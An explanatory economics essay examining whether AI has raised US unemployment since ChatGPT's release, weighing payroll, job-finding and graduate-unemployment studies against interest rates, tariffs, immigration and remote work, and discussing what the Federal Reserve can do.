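If machines did begin to replace workers entirely, output per hour should rise quickly while pay fell relative to the cost of living. Unemployment caused by a fall in spending might look similar at first, but those workers would find jobs again when spending recovered, while workers replaced by machines would stay unemployed even in a boom.

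## Artificial intelligence and joblessness since late 2022

ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot with a mass audience, appeared in November 2022, when American unemployment was close to its lowest rate in half a century. The rate had risen to 4% by the start of 2025 and about 4.5% by the end of that year. It then fell to 4.3% in April 2026, 4.2% in June and 4.0% in November, even though AI improved greatly that year and more firms used it. AI's effect on the national rate has probably been small so far, although many people blamed it for the earlier rise. It may still have made work harder to find for some people, and economists disagree about how many.

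### Few new jobs and low unemployment

The fall in unemployment coincided with very weak hiring. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). Forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and PBS News reported that the government had revised its figures for September and October down by 78,000. Private firms added 6,000 jobs in November, while governments cut 12,000. The November loss means little by itself because the margin of error for a single month is more than 100,000 jobs, but the slowdown over several months is stronger evidence of weak hiring.

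In *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?* (2026), the economist Justin Wolfers argues that unemployment can fall despite weak hiring because the labour force has been shrinking since January 2025 and the economy therefore needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. He found only one other quarter since 2000 in which job growth was this weak and unemployment fell.

Suppose 955 people have jobs and 45 are looking for one, so the unemployment rate is 4.5%. Ten workers retire, and employers replace only five of them, all with unemployed people. Employment falls to 950, but the unemployment rate also falls, to 4.0%, because 40 people are now unemployed in a labour force of 990.

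"Break-even job growth" is economists' term for the number of new jobs needed to keep the unemployment rate steady. For decades it was about 100,000 a month. Wolfers collected recent estimates, which differ mainly because nobody knows exactly how many immigrants are arriving and leaving.

| Source of estimate | Jobs needed each month |
|---|---|
| Kansas City Fed | 77,000 |
| Brookings and the American Enterprise Institute | 20,000 |
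| Federal Reserve Board staff | 5,000 |
| Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, in March 2026 | Around zero |
| Dallas Fed | Slightly below zero |

Job growth averaged 47,000 a month in the three months to November, which is more than enough on all but the first estimate.

A shrinking labour force can also be a bad sign. About 178,000 people left it in November and 1 million over the year. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that unemployment fell for what economists call the wrong reason. If AI were driving people to give up looking for work, the official unemployment rate would not include them. Wolfers instead points to retiring baby boomers and to net migration, which turned negative in 2025. In mid-2026, the share of people of prime working age with a job was near its highest in decades, which supports his explanation, since discouraged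 workers would have lowered it.

Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, went further and called the November figures "awesomely strong", because most people who want work already have it. The wage data support this view less. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, and employers desperate for staff would probably have offered more.

Immigrants also spend money, so employers create fewer jobs when fewer people arrive. Lower immigration has therefore not simply left more jobs for everyone else. The belief that each departing immigrant frees a job is another version of the lump-of-labour fallacy.

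### Young workers in exposed occupations

Harm to a small group may not show up in national totals. The best evidence that AI has left some people without jobs comes from the records of ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses these records to follow millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms until September 2025, and ranks occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI. Software developers and customer service representatives were among the most exposed, while nursing aides were much less exposed.

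In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 6% from late 2022 to September 2025, while employment of older workers rose by 6% to 9%. Firms that employ many young programmers might have cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations within the same firm at the same time, which removes the effect of cuts that hit all of a firm's occupations equally. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations still fell by 16% relative to the least exposed. This does not mean that 16% of the exposed jobs disappeared, because part of a relative decline can come from growth in the least exposed occupations.

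Other evidence also points towards AI. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do tasks for them, but grew where people mostly used it to help with their own work. In earlier years, even when unemployment jumped in 2020, an occupation's exposure to AI had not predicted how its young workers fared. Pay hardly changed, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues think may be because wages are sticky.

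Comparing workers within a firm does not rule out causes that affect some occupations more than others. When borrowing becomes expensive, a bank may cancel a new app but still need staff in its branches. It then hires fewer programmers, though AI has not taken over their work. If the bank keeps its experienced programmers and stops recruiting beginners, the payroll records would look much the same as if AI had replaced the beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that factors besides AI may have contributed.

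Fewer jobs for young programmers does not necessarily mean that more young people are unemployed. After dial telephones replaced operators, young women mostly found other work. Similarly, a graduate who cannot get a programming job may become a teacher or go back to university.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, measured unemployment directly, using the government's monthly household survey to study 22- to 25-year-olds who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in school. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when a new class starts looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu compared June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years.

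Monthly survey data show no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment rate in 2026, either on its own or relative to the rates for older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader measure did not rise significantly either. The survey includes few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest increase. And if AI had already raised graduate unemployment by 2024, some of the comparison years would reflect that increase.

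### Slower hiring without more layoffs

Unemployment can rise even if nobody loses a job to AI, because the unemployed may take longer to find work. If people lose and find jobs at constant rates and nobody enters or leaves the labour force, the unemployment rate settles at:

*share of workers who become unemployed each month ÷ (that share + share of the unemployed who find work each month)*

If 1% of workers become unemployed each month and 25% of the unemployed find work, the unemployment rate settles at 1 ÷ 26, or 3.8%. If only 20% find work, it settles at 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%, which is about one percentage point higher without any increase in layoffs.

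Kaymak's (2026) study for the Cleveland Fed, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations took longer to find new jobs, but they did not leave or lose their jobs any faster. This could be because firms used AI to avoid hiring while keeping their existing staff, or because firms had become cautious for other reasons.

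Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*. They grouped people by how steadily they usually worked. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the monthly chance of finding a job fell by 13 percentage points for people who were normally almost always employed, but by only 2 points for people who were often between jobs. In the Great Recession, the declines were 19 and 10 points. The recent gap is therefore unusual, and the job-finding rate fell most among people in occupations highly exposed to AI.

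In *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso calculated that workers in less exposed occupations accounted for about half of the overall decline in job finding from July 2023 to March 2026. Steadily employed people in highly exposed occupations accounted for at most a third, because few of the unemployed belong to this group. Unemployment rose by about one point between mid-2023 and the end of 2025, almost entirely because people found jobs more slowly. A third of that rise would be roughly 0.3 points, or half a million people.

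Even this may overstate AI's effect. Job-finding slowed most in occupations exposed to AI, such as programming, engineering and financial analysis, and Borovičková and Macaluso infer that AI was the cause. But people in these occupations also have more trouble finding work when technology firms and banks cut back. The only similar gap between exposed and other occupations in their data opened in the early 2000s. They attribute it to the spread of personal computers, but the collapse of internet companies in those years could also have left many programmers looking for work.

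### Why the studies disagree

*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research that contradicts the Cleveland and Richmond findings. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reported in July 2026 that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose jobs included many tasks that people use Claude to automate, relative to other workers. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. He noted that Claude could not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the government's database, and that people still had to direct Claude and catch its mistakes in complex work.

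Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI, but it is not obvious which answer would suit the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, so the low unemployment rate in 2026 does not yet prove him wrong.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers define exposure to AI. Borovičková and Macaluso use a measure devised before ChatGPT that compares each occupation's tasks with the technologies described in AI patents. McCrory uses records of what people ask Claude to do. An engineer may rank high on the first measure and much lower on the second. Researchers also count job losses differently. When a firm stops recruiting young programmers, a payroll study records a loss, but an unemployment study records one only if those people look for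 work and don't find it.

In August 2025, when unemployment was rising, the St. Louis Fed suggested that the country might be seeing the early stages of AI-driven displacement (CFO Brew, 2025). The payroll data of Brynjolfsson and colleagues end in September 2025, the same month in which Borovičková and Macaluso find that steadily employed people had the most trouble finding work. Fairlie and Wu studied the summer of 2026, when hiring conditions had improved. If AI had been the main cause of the earlier weakness, graduates should have done worse in 2026, because AI had become much more capable. They did not, which suggests that part of the earlier weakness had other causes, although the studies do not follow the same workers.

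### Other reasons for weak hiring

The Fed began a steep series of interest rate increases in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Young technology firms often depend on investors' money until they make a profit, and that money became harder to get. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) suggests that higher rates did more than AI to reduce entry-level jobs. Rates may still have been holding back hiring in late 2026, since CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak jobs report to high interest rates and inflation.

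Technology firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Meta, which owns Facebook, grew from about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019 to 87,000 in September 2022. It announced 11,000 layoffs three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, admitted that he had wrongly expected the surge in online business to last. After overhiring, a firm can go years without recruiting many beginners.

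Tariffs better explain caution across the whole economy. In April 2025 President Trump announced new taxes on imports from nearly every country, then repeatedly changed them. Firms that did not know what their materials would cost had a reason to postpone hiring. That uncertainty fits the rise in unemployment during 2025, but tariffs directly affect factories and shops much more than software companies, so they do not easily explain why office workers exposed to AI did worst. Lower immigration does not easily explain it either, since it should, if anything, have left those workers with fewer competitors.

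Remote work may explain more of the unemployment among graduates. According to AP's *Young and unemployed?* (2026), the New York Fed found that remote work had made employers more reluctant to hire inexperienced people and was the key driver of higher unemployment among recent graduates. Beginners may be harder to train remotely. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign of higher graduate unemployment in 2026 in occupations that people can do remotely. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in AI-exposed occupations lost ground even when the analysis excluded occupations that can be done remotely, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

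Some of the decline in graduates' prospects began long before late 2022. Before 2000, young graduates found work faster than people with only a high-school education, but research by Kaymak and Alexander Cline, described in Business Journal Daily, shows that this advantage has been shrinking since then. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that people with degrees are still less likely than others to be unemployed for six months or more, but the gap is closing. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* argues that young people's difficulties are real even if AI did not cause them.

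### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Some firms say they are cutting jobs because of AI. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced layoffs, counted about 1.2 million job cuts in 2025, of which employers attributed about 55,000 to AI. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1% of their workers each month, or roughly 50,000 people a day. The year's cuts attributed to AI therefore equalled about one day of ordinary layoffs and dismissals.

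These announcements are also unreliable evidence of AI's effect on jobs. Blaming AI makes a chief executive sound modern and efficient, while blaming weak sales or careless hiring may alarm investors. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, called AI a convenient scapegoat and said that until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. But Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he has reason to play down the harm.

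Firms may answer differently when they have less to gain from mentioning AI. In 2025 New York State added a box to its layoff notices for employers to tick if automation was a cause. By early 2026, none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices had ticked it. A Boston staffing firm said in January 2026 that some larger companies had laid people off to save money and that AI was not a factor, according to the Beige Book, the Fed's regular collection of reports from local businesses.

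Employers could also understate the role of AI. The same Beige Book mentions a technology services firm that had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead. Because no one lost a job, the pause would not appear in any count of layoffs. A company may also dismiss staff to help pay for data centres. AI is then in one sense the reason for the layoffs, even though it does not do the work of the people who left. Layoffs are near a record low and slower hiring accounts for the rise in unemployment, so announcements of job cuts are a poor measure of AI's main effect.

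### Spending on AI

Building AI creates jobs as well as threatening them. Data centres need electricians, concrete, power stations and computer chips, and the people who provide this labour and these goods spend their earnings elsewhere. In a May 2026 speech, the Fed governor Lisa Cook said companies had announced more than $1.5 trillion of data-centre plans, most of which they had yet to carry out. She also said pay had risen noticeably in specialist building trades. In November, manufacturers added 13,000 jobs, which Rainey attributes partly to AI investment, and construction firms added 8,000.

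The overall gain is smaller than these sums suggest, because American companies buy much of the equipment abroad. Some of the spending therefore creates jobs in other countries.

Suppose AI investment has made US output 0.5% higher than it would have been. By a common rule of thumb, a 1% rise in output lowers the unemployment rate by about half a percentage point, so unemployment would be about a quarter of a point lower. That is nearly as large as the greatest increase in unemployment attributable to AI under the Richmond estimates, so the two effects could roughly cancel out. The 0.5% is an assumption, and a smaller gain would offset less.

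AI could also cause unemployment if it disappoints investors. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* that Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell as chairman of the Fed, gave a warning about this in November 2026. He said that if returns fell short, share prices could drop and unemployment could rise notably. Builders and chip-factory workers would lose their jobs because orders had stopped, even though no machine had replaced them. The direct cause would be a fall in spending, although newspapers might well attribute the unemployment to AI.

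### Applying the five tests

An unemployment rate of 4.0% is not high, so there is little to explain. The tests can still help show what caused the small rise in 2025 and the fall that followed.

In *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR’s Policy Forum*, Daly (2026) described a "technology-driven growth boom", with real GDP up 2.1% over a year. Prices were rising by 3.7% a year, so total spending must have been growing by about 5% or 6%. That does not look like a general shortage of demand, and it gives no sign of the AI Layoff Trap, in which firms automate so much that they reduce their own sales.

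Productivity grew steadily but did not jump. Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is slower than the 2.6% a year of 1995–2001, when unemployment was low. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports faster growth in the third quarter alone, at an annual rate of 3.6%, but productivity growth often swings this much from one quarter to the next.

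Output and productivity grew at almost the same rate, so total hours worked must have barely changed. One would expect this if machines were supplying all the growth, or if the labour force had stopped growing and firms had to get more from the same number of people. If machines were supplying all the growth, unemployment should have risen during 2026, but it fell.

Joblessness was partly concentrated in the occupations more exposed to AI, as the machine explanation predicts. This is the best evidence that AI had an effect, though workers in less exposed occupations also took longer to find jobs.

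Employers had 7.7 million vacancies in October, more than the 6.9 million people unemployed the following month. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that the openings rate had risen from a low of 4.0% in December 2025 to 4.6%. In October alone, openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, which are among the fields most vulnerable to AI. These are only one month's figures, and firms had not yet started hiring faster. But if AI had permanently reduced the need for office workers, employers should have been advertising fewer of these jobs.

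The result of the spending test is less clear. The Fed cut interest rates three times in late 2025. Over the following year vacancies rose and unemployment fell, as they normally do when demand recovers. If the unemployed had been unsuited to the available work, vacancies could have risen without much fall in unemployment. However, a shrinking labour force would also have lowered unemployment and left jobs unfilled. Nobody has yet worked out how much of the improvement came from the rate cuts.

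### What central banks can do about it

Whether weak spending or machines cause joblessness matters most to central banks, because interest rates work mainly by changing how much people spend. Suppose AI replaces a million office workers while total spending grows normally. If the central bank cuts interest rates, more people will want to build houses, but most builders already have work. Unless the office workers can quickly learn to build, construction firms will compete for the same builders, and builders' pay and house prices will rise while the office workers stay unemployed.

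In a February 2026 speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Cook said that if AI raises productivity, growth could stay strong while unemployment rises. In that case, she said, ordinary monetary policy "may not be able to ameliorate an AI-caused unemployment spell" without adding to inflation. She thought education and training policies might be better suited to the task.

Her warning does not apply to all unemployment that starts with a machine. If people are out of work only because firms have been slow to cut prices after productivity rose, lower interest rates could bring the jobs back without much inflation. That depends on whether the unemployed can do the extra work that customers would pay for. A central bank can look for clues in vacancies and pay. Rising pay for electricians alongside falling pay for analysts suggests a mismatch, while few vacancies and weak pay everywhere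 suggest that spending is too low.

In 2026 the Fed's more immediate concern was inflation. Warsh had argued that AI would make the economy more efficient, so that it could grow without inflation and the Fed could perhaps cut rates. Many of his colleagues blamed data centres for pushing prices up, and by November many favoured further rate increases, possibly as soon as December. Both views of AI could be right at different times, since firms have to buy chips and electricity before AI can make them more productive. When Cook spoke in May, electricity prices had already risen by about 5% in a year. In *Economic outlook* (2026), a July speech, she said that high inflation worried her more than the risks to employment.

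Misreading the cause of unemployment could do harm either way. If the Fed cut rates to help people whom AI had replaced, it could add to inflation that was already well above its 2% goal. If it mistook weak spending for structural change, as Kocherlakota came to think he had done in 2010, people could be out of work for years unnecessarily. That mistake would be especially easy to make after a crash in AI investment. Many of the people who lost their jobs would be office workers in occupations exposed to AI, so the Fed might wrongly conclude that AI had replaced them and that lower interest rates could not help.
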